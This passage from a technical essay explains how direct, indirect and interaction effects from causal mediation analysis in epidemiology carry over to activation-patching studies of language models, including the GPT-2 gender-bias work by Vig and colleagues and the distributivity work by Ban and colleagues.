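In a network, composition holds by construction as long as the patch only replaces a number with the same number, so if the output changes, the code has an error. Composition could fail with people, because patients who would have taken two aspirins anyway might behave differently if a doctor handed them the tablets.

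A quick way to test the patching is to run both the baseline and changed inputs, each with the mediator's value from that same input patched in. All the logits should match those of the unpatched runs to within rounding error. Comparing only the log odds isn't enough, because an error that raised the logits of "he" and "she" equally would cancel out.

Several common mistakes will cause a mismatch:

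- The code saves the activation before a rescaling step and writes it back after that step.
- It saves from one token position and writes to another.
- It keeps a reference to the activation instead of a copy, so a later run changes the saved value.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is still on.

A patch that never takes effect will also pass this test, so it helps to add a patch whose result is known in advance. Vig and colleagues note that patching all neurons at once must reproduce the total effect, which leaves a direct effect of zero. Replacing the whole residual stream after some layer, at every position, has the same effect because the later layers have no other source of information about the input. A baseline run with this patch must therefore give L11. If it gives L00 instead, the patch isn't taking effect.

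Neither test will detect code that consistently patches the wrong component, for example because its layer numbering starts at one while the model's starts at zero.

### Noising, denoising and the choice of baseline

Many patching papers describe their experiments in different terms. They call one input clean, usually the one on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and the other corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda define two kinds of patching:

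- Noising means running the clean input with an activation from the corrupted run. It tests whether the component's clean value is necessary for the behaviour.
- Denoising means running the corrupted input with an activation from the clean run. It tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give very different results and are not mirror images of each other.

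If the clean input is the changed input, noising gives L10, and the fall from the clean result is L11 − L10, the TIE. Denoising gives L01, and the rise from the corrupted result is L01 − L00, the PIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who use this convention, report an average effect of 0.29 from noising and 2.58 from denoising for one attention head in GPT-2 small, so whether a head looks important can depend on the method.

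The correspondence reverses if an author treats the clean sentence as the baseline and the corruption as the change, which is equally natural. Noising then gives L01 and denoising gives L10. We therefore need to know which input is the baseline to tell which effect "noising" refers to.

Swapping the baseline in the nurse example shows what happens to the numbers. The four runs are the same, but L00 trades places with L11, and L10 with L01:

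| Effect | nurse → man | man → nurse |
|---|---|---|
| TE | 4.55 | −4.55 |
| PDE | 2.98 | −3.77 |
| TDE | 3.77 | −2.98 |
| PIE | 0.78 | −1.57 |
| TIE | 1.57 | −0.78 |
| INT | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Swapping the two inputs changes the sign of the total effect. The new pure indirect effect (PIE) is minus the old total indirect effect (TIE), and the new TIE is minus the old PIE. The direct effects follow the same pattern. The symmetry of the log odds ratio therefore holds for the total effect but not for the individual direct and indirect effects.

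Pearl used this reversal in 2001 to relate the three effects in nonlinear models. In one of his equations, the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, that is 2.98 − (−1.57) = 4.55. This is equivalent to TE = PDE + TIE, because the TIE is the negative of the reverse change's indirect effect. An exact split for nonlinear models that needs no logarithm was therefore available nine years before the theorem about odds ratios.

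In medicine the baseline is often obvious. Daniel and colleagues suggest that, when comparing a new treatment with the standard one, effects are easiest to interpret if they hold everything else at its value under the standard treatment. With prompts, it is harder to say whether "nurse" or "man" should be the baseline, or whether a singular or a plural subject should be. So a paper that reports only one patched run should state which input it ran and which input supplied the activation.

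### What authors mean by "natural indirect effect"

"Natural direct effect" causes little trouble, because Pearl, Vig and colleagues, Ban and colleagues, and Steen and Vansteelandt all use it for the PDE. "Natural indirect effect", or NIE, has two meanings:

| Source | Meaning of NIE | Definition in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | PIE | L01 − L00 |
| Vig and colleagues | PIE, measured as a proportional change in odds | The same two runs, but (odds₀₁ / odds₀₀) − 1 |
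| Ban and colleagues | TIE | L11 − L10 |
| Steen and Vansteelandt | TIE | L11 − L10 |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | TIE | L11 − L10 |
| Daniel and colleagues | Either, with "pure" or "total" added to the name | L01 − L00 or L11 − L10 |

Most of these authors worked with other outcomes, so the last column translates their definitions into log odds.

An author's citations don't always show which meaning is intended. Steen and Vansteelandt write that Pearl adopted and renamed the definitions of Robins and Greenland, but this is true only of the direct effect. Pearl's indirect effect is the PIE, while Robins and Greenland's is the TIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite Pearl beside their definition of the NIE as the TIE, then explain in a footnote that Pearl's version holds the input at baseline. They chose the TIE because noising is more common in practice.

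The input to the patched run reliably shows which indirect effect was measured. It is the PIE if the run uses the baseline input and the TIE if it uses the changed input. The CausalGym scores, for example, are PIEs, so adding a PDE to one of them would not generally give the total effect.

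## What VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proved, and what carries over to networks

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt wrote their 2010 paper in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* for researchers who have data on patients but cannot observe the same patient under two different conditions. The paper deals with yes/no outcomes such as death. Researchers usually analyze these with logistic regression, which models the log odds of the event as a weighted sum of other variables. Epidemiologists already had two ways to estimate an indirect effect from regressions, but the two could disagree when the regression was logistic.

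### Two older methods

VanderWeele (2015), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes both. Let A be the exposure, M the mediator, Y the outcome and C a background covariate such as age. The difference method fits two regressions for the outcome, one without the mediator and one with it:

average Y = φ0 + φ1A + φ4C

average Y = θ0 + θ1A + θ2M + θ4C

It takes θ1 as the direct effect and φ1 − θ1 as the indirect effect, which is how far the exposure's coefficient falls when the mediator enters the regression. The product method keeps the second regression and adds one for the mediator:

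average M = β0 + β1A + β2C

Its indirect effect is θ2β1, the exposure's effect on the mediator times the mediator's effect on the outcome.

With a continuous outcome and mediator and ordinary linear regressions, the two methods always give the same number. With logistic regression they can differ, as Rijnhart et al. (2019) note, citing earlier simulation studies. VanderWeele explains that adding a variable to a logistic regression tends to make the other coefficients larger, even if the new variable is not a confounder. Adding the mediator may therefore lower the exposure's coefficient because of mediation and raise it because of the extra variable. If the two changes cancel, the difference method finds no mediation even though there is some.

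### The identity

The 2010 paper starts from definitions that don't refer to any regression. Imagine that everyone in a group with the same covariates has exposure a, and that each person's mediator has the value it would take for that person under exposure m. Let O(a, m) be the odds of the event in that group, meaning the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. In this notation, the definitions that Doretti, Raggi and Stanghellini (2018), in *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome*, restate from the paper are:

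odds ratio for the natural direct effect = O(1, 0) / O(0, 0)

odds ratio for the natural indirect effect = O(1, 1) / O(1, 0)

odds ratio for the total effect = O(1, 1) / O(0, 0)

Multiplying the first two gives the third, so in logarithms PDE + TIE = TE. The paper's "natural indirect effect" is therefore the TIE.

This identity is the first of the paper's two contributions. Like the split of a network's log odds, it allows for interaction and nonlinearity and holds whether the outcome is common or rare.

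### The regression formulas

The identity doesn't tell an epidemiologist what O(1, 0) is, and nobody can observe it. The paper's second contribution is a set of formulas for estimating the two effects from ordinary regressions. The simplest version assumes that

log odds of Y = θ0 + θ1A + θ2M + θ4C

M = β0 + β1A + β2C + noise

where the noise has a normal distribution with constant variance. If the event is also rare, then for each unit of exposure

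log odds ratio for the direct effect ≈ θ1

log odds ratio for the indirect effect ≈ θ2β1

The second line is the product method's answer, now with a causal definition and a list of conditions behind it.

The derivation requires the event to be rare, so that its odds nearly equal its probability and each person's probability is approximately e raised to the weighted sum. This exponential is a product of separate factors, which makes it easy to average over people. Changing the exposure while everyone's mediator stays the same multiplies the average by exp(θ1). Raising everyone's mediator by β1 multiplies it by exp(θ2β1). The noise contributes another factor, the average of exp(θ2 × noise), which is the same in all three odds and cancels from their ratios.

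To allow for interaction, the paper adds a term θ3AM to the outcome regression. For an exposure that goes from 0 to 1, the formulas become

indirect ≈ (θ2 + θ3)β1

direct ≈ θ1 + θ3(β0 + β2C + θ2σ²) + ½θ3²σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The indirect effect uses θ2 + θ3, the mediator's slope among exposed people, because the TIE changes the mediator while the exposure is present. The PIE would use the slope among unexposed people and equal θ2β1, so INT is θ3β1. The direct effect now depends on β0 + β2C, the typical level of the mediator without the exposure, since the exposure does more at some levels of the mediator than at others. The σ² terms come from averaging over people whose mediators differ. Valeri and VanderWeele (2013), in *Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation*, extended the formulas to yes/no mediators and to outcomes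 that are counts.

All of these formulas also need four conditions about confounding, which Valeri and VanderWeele set out as follows:

1. The exposure and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
2. The mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
3. The exposure and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause.
4. The exposure does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

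Randomising the exposure ensures that the first and third conditions hold, but not the second. VanderWeele gives the example of a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients who received the therapy had fewer symptoms of depression three months later but also used more antidepressants. Researchers wanted to know whether the drugs explained the benefit. A regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use gave the drugs a positive coefficient, as if they made depression worse, so the analysis got the sign of the indirect effect wrong despite the randomisation. VanderWeele's explanation is that people in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement, were more likely both to take antidepressants and to be depressed.

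Kaufman (2010), in *Decomposing with a Lot of Supposing*, an invited commentary in the same issue of the journal, questioned the approach. The assumptions include several conditional independencies and require that the effects of the exposure and the mediator do not vary across covariate groups. Kaufman also regarded the odds ratio as a deficient causal measure and thought natural effects would rarely be a viable target in observational epidemiology. These criticisms apply to the second contribution and the choice of scale, but do not affect the identity.

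### When the outcome is common

VanderWeele mentions 10% as a common cutoff for a rare outcome. Doretti and colleagues point out that the outcome has to be rare in every combination of exposure and mediator, which is stricter than being rare overall.

An invented example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose an exposure doubles the odds of an event, and a mediator that a person either has or lacks multiplies them by 5, without interaction. The mediator is present in 20% of people without the exposure and in 60% with it. The first row below gives the odds ratios from the rare-outcome formulas, and the other two rows give the exact values for a rare and a common event:

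| Odds of the event with neither exposure nor mediator | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-outcome formulas | 2.00 | 1.89 | 3.78 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 3.77 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 3.31 |

When the event is common, the formulas overstate the total odds ratio by 14%, but the exact direct and indirect effects still multiply to the exact total, apart from rounding.

Later work relaxed the conditions one at a time. In *Formulae for Causal Mediation Analysis in an Odds Ratio Context*, Tchetgen Tchetgen showed that without interaction, the mediator's noise does not have to be normal, only independent of the exposure and the covariates, because its contribution then cancels whatever its distribution. With interaction, the indirect effect formula still holds without normality, but the direct effect formula needs a correction.

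Tchetgen Tchetgen also dropped the rare outcome, at the price of assuming that the noise follows a "bridge" distribution. Averaging a logistic regression over bridge-distributed noise gives another logistic regression with smaller coefficients. Without interaction, the direct and indirect effects become kθ1 and kθ2β1, where

k = 1 / √(1 + 3θ2²σ²/π²)

Gasparin, Scarpa and Stanghellini (2023), in *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models*, derive the same factor as an approximation for normal noise. Since k multiplies both the direct and indirect effects, the mediator's share of the total log odds ratio does not change.

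The factor also shows how badly the older methods can disagree. If θ1 = 2, θ2 = 2, β1 = 0.5 and σ² = 1, then k is about 0.67, the direct effect is 1.34, the indirect effect is 0.67 and the total effect is 2.02. The product method gives an indirect effect of 1, which is about 50% too large. The difference method subtracts the exposure's coefficient in the regression with the mediator (2) from its coefficient in the regression without it (2.02). This gives an indirect effect of 0.02, although a third of the total effect passes through the mediator.

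For a yes/no mediator, Doretti and colleagues derived exact formulas that work for outcomes of any frequency and allow interactions, including those with the covariates. Their direct effect is the regression coefficient plus a correction that depends on both regressions. In the invented example with even starting odds, this correction multiplies the odds ratio of 2 by 0.96, which gives the 1.92 in the table. For continuous mediators, Gasparin and colleagues describe a method by Samoilenko and Lefebvre that averages over the mediator numerically. The method is essentially unbiased in simulations when the regressions are correct, but it gives no interpretable formula.

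In *An empirical evaluation of approximate and exact regression-based causal mediation approaches*, Caubet, L'Espérance and colleagues compared the approximate and exact methods on simulated case-control studies, which recruit people according to whether they had the outcome. Each scenario used 1,000 data sets of 1,000 people. In one scenario with a yes/no mediator, the true odds ratio for the direct effect was 2.152 and the approximate method averaged 2.166. In another, the true value was 3.529, and the approximate method averaged 5.039, an error of 43%, while the exact method averaged 3.617. All these estimates were weighted to correct for case-control sampling. Without the weighting, even the exact method was 23% too low in the second scenario. Caubet and colleagues advise avoiding the approximate formulas, or using them with caution, when the outcome is not rare.

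Another remedy is to use risk ratios instead of odds ratios. Naimi (2015) argues that this entirely avoids the complications of splitting effects with odds ratios. VanderWeele likewise recommends a regression for the logarithm of the probability when outcomes are common, because the 2010 formulas then apply to risk ratios even if the outcome isn't rare.

### Smoking, birth weight and infant deaths

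The statistical software company SAS illustrates its mediation procedure with a sample of US infant mortality data from 2003. The exposure is smoking by the mother, the mediator is a birth weight below 2,500 grams, and the outcome is death within a year. Of the 93,292 infants in the analysis, 527 (0.56%) died. The outcome regression includes an interaction between smoking and low birth weight.

The odds ratio is 1.3626 for the natural direct effect and 1.2528 for the natural indirect effect. Their product is 1.7071, which matches the odds ratio for the total effect. On the log scale, 0.3094 + 0.2254 = 0.5348.

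SAS also reports the PIE, which has an odds ratio of 1.325. Multiplying this by the odds ratio for the PDE gives 1.81 instead of 1.71, a mismatch that comes from pairing the PDE with the PIE.

The agreement at 1.7071 confirms only that the arithmetic is right. The figure 1.2528 measures an effect of birth weight only if the conditions about confounding hold. The analysis adjusts for the mother's age, race, education, marital status and drinking, but not for birth defects, which can both lower an infant's weight and cause its death, so the second condition is doubtful. SAS describes the analysis as purely illustrative.

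The data also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty about the mediated share. SAS estimates that low birth weight mediates 49% of the effect, measured as excess relative risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 68%. On the log odds scale, the share would be 42%.

### The assumptions in a network

When researchers can compute all four runs, most of the 2010 assumptions hold automatically or have no job to do:

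| Assumption | Example of a failure in patients | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| No common cause of exposure and outcome | Sicker patients choose the drug | The researcher sets the input |
| No common cause of exposure and mediator | Patients prone to headaches avoid the drug | The researcher sets the input |
| No common cause of mediator and outcome | Bereavement leads to both antidepressant use and depression | The patch sets the mediator |
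| No such common cause that the exposure affects | The drug causes insomnia, which affects both aspirin use and recovery | Usually false, but harmless |
| Correct regression models | The mediator's effect is not a straight line | There is no regression to fit |
| Normally distributed mediator | A few people have extreme values | One pair of inputs gives only two mediator values |
| Rare outcome | Half the patients recover | The odds come straight from the output |

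The condition in the fourth row rules out common causes of the mediator and outcome that the exposure affects, but nearly every mediator beyond the first layer has them. For example, a component in an early layer responds to the change from "nurse" to "man" and then influences both the output and a later neuron that serves as the mediator. This would be a serious problem in a study of patients. In a network, the run that gives L10 lets the early component respond to "man" while the patch holds the neuron at its "nurse" value, so the early component's other influence on the output falls within the direct effect.

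Doretti and colleagues write the fourth condition as an independence across two exposures, like the one Pearl's conditions require. *Interval identification of natural effects in the presence of outcome-related unmeasured confounding* (2024) points out that even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee this independence, because it involves more than one experimental setting at once. A patched run combines the two settings, so the researcher does not have to assume the independence.

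The assumptions of a normally distributed mediator and a rare outcome are unnecessary for a different reason. Epidemiologists need them to average over people whose mediators vary even when their exposure and covariates are the same. A single pair of prompts has no such variation, so σ² is zero and k is 1. If the log odds were a weighted sum of the input and the mediator, θ1 and θ2β1 would be exactly the direct and indirect effects, however common the outcome. A network's log odds are not such a sum. A regression with an interaction term would fit the four log odds perfectly, but it would only reproduce the PDE, PIE and INT that the researcher already has.

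The odds in the 2010 paper describe a group of people, whereas a network gives odds for each prompt. A researcher could average the probabilities over many prompts and then take the odds, which is closest to the 2010 definitions, or average the log odds of the separate prompts. Both procedures split the total effect exactly into direct and indirect effects, but they can give different effects because odds ratios are noncollapsible.

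The regression formulas would matter again if researchers could record a mediator but not set it, for example if they had only logs of a model's activations. Like epidemiologists, they would then have to rely on the assumptions about confounding, including the fourth, which a network usually violates.

### What the citation supports

Ban and colleagues are right to cite the 2010 paper for the exact split in log odds, but the split is exact because of how the direct and indirect effects are paired, not because of the logarithm. Valeri and VanderWeele credit the exact split to Pearl's 2001 paper. The 2010 paper extended it to odds ratios and gave epidemiologists a way to estimate its parts. Research on neural networks uses the definitions and the identity but doesn't need the estimation method, which is where nearly all of the paper's assumptions apply.

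A more informative citation would name the two effects, as in "on the log odds scale, the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect sum to the total effect".

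## The decomposition in two published studies: gender bias and distributive predicates

In 2020 Vig and colleagues measured direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 and found that they nearly added up to the total effect. Two years later Ban and colleagues changed the definition of the indirect effect so that the two would add up exactly. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so their findings about those models are now mostly of historical interest. Their definitions still matter because later papers use one or the other, often without stating which.

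### Pronouns and attention heads

For their experiments on attention heads, Vig and colleagues used Winobias and Winogender, two existing collections of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which has two possible continuations. "Was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, the stereotypical reading, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The outcome is the network's probability of "was screaming" divided by its probability of "was caring", and the edit changes "she" to "he". If the network associates farmers with men, the edit should raise the ratio.

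The study scores a continuation with several tokens by the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so this ratio is not quite the odds of one continuation against the other. Both continuations begin with "was", which has the same probability in each. If each continuation has two tokens, that probability cancels and the ratio is the square root of the odds of "screaming" against "caring". An edit that raises the ratio by 25% on such a sentence therefore raises those odds by 56%.

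The mediator is a head's attention weights, the proportions in which it gathers information from the current and earlier positions. Vig and colleagues patched the weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, first for each head separately and then for all heads at once. To get the direct effect, they ran the prompt with "he" but gave the head its attention weights from the "she" prompt. This run corresponds to L10. To get the indirect effect, they ran the prompt with "she" but gave the head its attention weights from the "he" prompt. This run corresponds to L01, so their indirect effect is the PIE.

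The direct effect can be nonzero even when every attention head is patched. Changing the pronoun alters its own vector, which still reaches the output when the attention weights are held fixed. The vectors at earlier positions stay the same because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Vig and colleagues suggest that "he" may make "was caring" less likely than "she" does, regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions.

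### Total effects by model size

All effects in the study are proportional changes in the ratio, so a total effect of 0.25 means that changing "she" to "he" raised the ratio by 25% on average. The main results use a filtered set of sentences. Vig and colleagues removed those on which the edit lowered the ratio, and then the bottom quarter of those with a positive effect. The table gives the total effects with and without this filter for the 160 sentences in the Winobias development set, and with the filter for Winogender:

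| Model | Parameters | Winobias, filtered | Sentences kept | Winobias, all 160 | Winogender, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 million | 0.118 | 61 | 0.012 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.249 | 87 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.774 | 99 | 0.474 | 0.322 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.751 | 94 | 0.427 | 0.364 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 1.049 | 101 | 0.660 | 0.342 |

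The effect mostly grows with model size, with or without the filter. Vig and colleagues think larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases.

The filter changes the size of the effects more than their order. In the distilled model, 61 sentences remained after the bottom quarter of the positive ones was removed, so about 81 of the 160 had a positive effect. We would expect this if the edit moved the ratio up or down at random, and the unfiltered mean of 0.012 is consistent with this. In GPT-2 XL, about 135 of the 160 were positive. Selecting sentences by their total effect also produces a small positive mean in a network that has learned nothing, which may be why GPT-2 small with random weights scored 0.07 on Winobias. Since the filter depends on the model, each filtered mean is taken over a somewhat different set of sentences.

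### An approximate split

The indirect effects were concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. Patching ten heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all 144. Of the three heads with the largest indirect effects, one attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person.

Vig and colleagues then compared the total effect with the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The two were close for each of the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 small, and for all heads patched together in each of the five models. In every model except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, so most of the change passed through the attention weights.

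Patching all heads together is a harder test than patching one head, because it makes the indirect effect a large part of the total. When a single head has a small indirect effect, fixing its attention hardly changes the output, so the direct effect nearly equals the total effect. The sum of the direct and indirect effects will then be close to the total almost regardless of how the head interacts with the rest of the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total effect is 0.25, the PIE is 0.02 and the TIE is 0.03. The PDE is then 0.22, and adding the PIE gives 0.24, only 4% below the total. But the TIE is 50% larger than the PIE, so the two give substantially different estimates of how much the head matters.

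Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text token by token, gave similar results. Results were mixed for masked language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. These models have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several tokens, so Vig and colleagues tried six. In the large version of BERT, the total effect ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the scoring method, a roughly threefold difference that arises before direct and indirect effects are paired.

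### The condition behind it

Why should the sum come close in a nonlinear network? Vig and colleagues give a condition, their Equation 11. If y is the ratio of the two probabilities and the subscripts work as they do for L, the condition is

y11 − y10 = y01 − y00

Adding y10 − y00 to both sides turns the left side into the total change, y11 − y00, and the right side into the direct change plus the indirect change, both measured from baseline. Dividing both sides by y00 gives the proportional effects the study uses, and averaging over sentences gives the result for the whole collection.

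The left side of Equation 11 is the TIE and the right side is the PIE, both as plain differences in the ratio. The condition therefore requires a head's attention weights to have the same effect whether the prompt contains "he" or "she". Vig and colleagues identify it as a version of the no-interaction assumption in the mediation literature. They state it for every sentence, but the average TIE and PIE can be equal even if the condition fails for individual sentences, because differences with opposite signs can cancel.

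In a footnote, Vig and colleagues cite VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's *Conceptual issues concerning mediation, interventions and composition* (2009) on which decompositions can be guaranteed. That paper compares the counterfactual definitions of direct and indirect effects with the regression approach common in the social sciences, and shows that the counterfactual definitions are more general. Vig and colleagues write that some decompositions are possible even for nonlinear models in which the intervention and the mediator interact, but that without further assumptions the total effect need not equal the natural direct effect plus the natural indirect effect.

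This is correct for their indirect effect. But they could have guaranteed the sum by using the left side of Equation 11 as the indirect effect instead of the right side. The sum would have been exact on the proportional scale they were already using, and it would have required no new runs because they had computed all four values of y. They do mention alternative decompositions as a direction for future work, citing the 2009 paper again.

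### How well the condition held

In an appendix to the study, Vig and colleagues tested Equation 11 by computing both sides for every attention head on every Winobias example, dividing them by the baseline ratio, and fitting a straight line. The slope was 1.04, the intercept 0.00 and the R² (the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for) 0.78. In the terms used here, the TIE was about 4% larger than the PIE along the fitted line.

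This is better evidence than the near-equality of the sums, because it compares the two indirect effects with each other rather than with a much larger total. The agreement was still only approximate. An R² of 0.78 leaves 22% of the variation unexplained, so for one head on one sentence the two effects could differ by much more than the slope suggests. In the most extreme case, which the authors left off the plot to keep it readable, the PIE was 0.60 and the TIE was 1.07, nearly 80% larger.

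The finding also comes from a favourable case, because changing one pronoun is a small edit and the mediator was only a set of attention weights.

### What distributivity means

Ban and colleagues applied mediation analysis to a question about meaning. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed and that Lin laughed, because "laughed" applies to each of them separately. Linguists call such a predicate distributive. "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" is ambiguous, because they may each have pushed a rock or they may have pushed one together. A reader can therefore be less certain that Mia pushed a rock on her own than that she laughed.

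Distributivity is a useful test because the sentences look alike. A network that relies on shared words would treat both inferences the same way, since "Mia", "laughed" and "pushed a rock" all appear in the premises. A network must use the predicate's meaning to tell the inferences apart.

Each item in the DistNLI dataset pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The right answer is entailment when the predicate is distributive and non-entailment when it is ambiguous. The edit replaces a distributive predicate with an ambiguous one. The outcome is the odds of non-entailment, a ratio of probabilities modeled on the one in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), an earlier mediation study of how models match verbs to their subjects. The edit should raise these odds in a model that is sensitive to the difference between the two kinds of predicate.

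Non-entailment here combines "neutral" and "contradiction", which is convenient but hides which of the two a model favours. If Mia and Lin pushed a rock, the hypothesis that Mia pushed a rock is uncertain, not false, so the right label is "neutral". A shift towards "contradiction" would also raise the measured effect, even though that label is wrong. Other tests of distributivity depend on separating the two labels. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), one premise is that only Taro and Jiro came, and the hypothesis is that only Taro came. Because "came" is distributive, the premise entails that Jiro came, which contradicts the hypothesis. A measure that merged the labels could not show whether a model had correctly chosen "contradiction" over "neutral".

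### Model size, vocabulary and neurons

Ban and colleagues conclude that the extent of the models' understanding is associated with their size and vocabulary size. But a response to the swap does not by itself show an understanding of distributivity, because a total effect includes the effects of everything that the edit changes. Replacing "laughed" with "pushed a rock", for example, adds an object as well as an ambiguity, and a model might respond to the object. A control that swapped one distributive predicate for another with a similar difference in form would show how much of the total effect comes from such differences.

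Ban and colleagues patched individual neurons to find where the effect passed through the models. Their indirect effect is the TIE, so the patched run uses the sentence pair with the ambiguous predicate but gives the neuron the value it had with the distributive one. The TIE measures how much of the shift towards non-entailment this patch removes.

### Was the change of definition necessary?

Ban and colleagues replaced the earlier pure indirect effect (PIE) because, with it, the direct and indirect effects are not guaranteed to add up to the total effect in a nonlinear model. This reason is sound, and it applies equally to *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, which also used the PIE.

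The new pairing did not require the accompanying change of scale. *Causal mediation analysis* (2021), a guide to estimating these effects, uses the same pairing for differences, where the parts add up to the total effect, and for risk ratios and odds ratios, where they multiply to give it.

Changing the scale without changing the pairing could have made the sum of the direct and indirect effects match the total effect less closely. Suppose that the total effect of 0.249 for GPT-2 small on Winobias came from one sentence and split exactly, on the proportional scale, into a direct effect of 0.100 and a PIE of 0.149. The corresponding ratios are 1.100 and 1.149, and their logarithms, 0.095 and 0.139, add up to 0.234. This is about 5% more than 0.222, the logarithm of the total ratio of 1.249. The gap is small because the two scales nearly agree for effects of this size.

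In the neuron experiments, the total effects were often above 100. If a direct effect of 56 and a PIE of 56 added up exactly to a total effect of 112, the logarithms of the corresponding ratios would be 4.04 each and sum to 8.09, while the logarithm of the total ratio would be 4.73. An exact decomposition on the old scale would therefore be far from exact on the log scale. The new pairing avoids this problem on both scales.

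Ranking neurons by their indirect effects does not require the direct and indirect effects to sum exactly to the total effect, so the choice of indirect effect should depend on what it measures. In the distributivity task, the PIE would show whether giving a neuron its "pushed a rock" value is enough to make the model uncertain about an inference about laughing. The TIE shows whether restoring the neuron's "laughed" value removes the uncertainty about pushing a rock. A neuron that works only together with other parts of the network may have a high TIE and a PIE near zero. The TIE therefore seems the better choice for studying which neurons the model relies on when it responds to ambiguity, and this is a stronger reason for the new definition than the exact sum.

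One more run per neuron, on the baseline sentences with the neuron patched to its changed value, would give L01 and make it possible to compare the two indirect effects on every scale.

### Later use

Researchers have not settled on either definition, or on log odds. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, used changes in probability. The survey by Mueller and colleagues gives a general formula, which is the output for one input with the mediator at its natural value, minus the output for the same input with the mediator at some other value. This difference is the TIE if the input is the changed one and the other mediator value comes from the baseline. If the roles are reversed, it is the negative of the PIE.

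The ambiguity can affect people's conclusions. An appendix to *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the total effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect, and infers that a weak indirect effect implies a strong direct one. When the total effect is large, a weak TIE does imply a strong PDE, but a weak PIE does not. In the example of the drug that works only with aspirin, both pure effects are zero, although the patient recovers.

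Vaidvanathan and colleagues use a combination close to that of Ban and colleagues, whom they do not cite. Their main indirect effect is the TIE, and in their experiments on indirect object identification they measure it in logit differences. They also tested how much the choice of indirect effect matters by ranking the attention heads of GPT-2 small by mean TIE and by mean PIE. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.603 on the gender bias task from the 2020 study and 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task.

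A rank correlation of 0.603 is compatible with a fitted slope of 1.04. A few heads with large effects largely determine the slope, while the rank correlation gives equal weight to every head, including the many whose effects are close to zero and can be reordered by tiny differences. The mediators also differed, since Vig and colleagues patched only the attention weights and Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched a head's whole output. A slope near 1 is therefore not enough to justify using one indirect effect in place of the other to rank heads.

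## Measuring the interaction between the direct and indirect routes

Both exact splits hide the interaction, INT, because each includes all of it in either the direct or the indirect effect. Two parts that add up to the total could therefore come from a network with no interaction, or from one where the interaction is the whole effect, as with the patient who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin.

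A third exact split assigns half of the interaction to each effect. In the nurse example, where INT is 0.79, this makes the indirect effect 1.175 and the direct effect 3.375, for a total of 4.55. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, gives the same split. This split has the advantage that reversing the edit changes only the signs of the two parts, but it still doesn't show the interaction separately.

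### Splits with three and four parts

VanderWeele's three-way split, from 2013, reports the interaction separately:

TE = PDE + PIE + INT

In the nurse example, 4.55 = 2.98 + 0.78 + 0.79, so the interaction is about as large as the PIE. Reporting it separately means we don't have to assign it to the direct or indirect effect, but the choice of baseline still matters. When "man" is the baseline instead, INT stays at 0.79 while every other effect changes sign. Changing the mediator and the rest of the network together therefore has a larger effect than the sum of the two separate changes in the original direction, and a smaller one in the reverse direction. The same happens with the patient who needs both drugs. If the patient starts with neither, adding one has no effect until the other is added. If the patient starts with both, removing either one loses the whole recovery, and removing the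 other makes no further difference. The choice of baseline prompt can therefore affect whether a component seems to complement the rest of the network or duplicate it.

VanderWeele's four-way split, from 2014, also divides the PDE. It needs a reference value for the mediator, written m\*, which is the same whatever the input. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the effect of changing the input while the mediator stays at that value:

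CDE = L(1, m\*) − L(0, m\*)

Here m\* is an activation, such as zero, that need not occur on either input. The rest of the PDE is called the reference interaction:

reference interaction = PDE − CDE

TE = CDE + reference interaction + INT + PIE

Four patients, each of whom recovers only if given the drug, illustrate the four parts. The reference value is no aspirin.

| What cures the patient | When the patient takes aspirin | Part that contains the recovery |
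|---|---|---|
| The drug alone | Never | CDE |
| The drug and aspirin together | Every day | Reference interaction |
| The drug and aspirin together | Only when given the drug | INT |
| Aspirin alone | Only when given the drug | PIE |

The second and third patients both need the combination of drugs and differ only in their habits. The drug changes aspirin use only in the third patient, so only that patient's recovery involves mediation.

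For a network, the four-way split requires two more runs, one on each input with the mediator set to m\*. Suppose setting the mediator to zero gives log odds of −2.30 on the nurse prompt and 0.10 on the man prompt (both invented). The CDE is then 2.40 and the reference interaction is 0.58, which sum to the PDE of 2.98.

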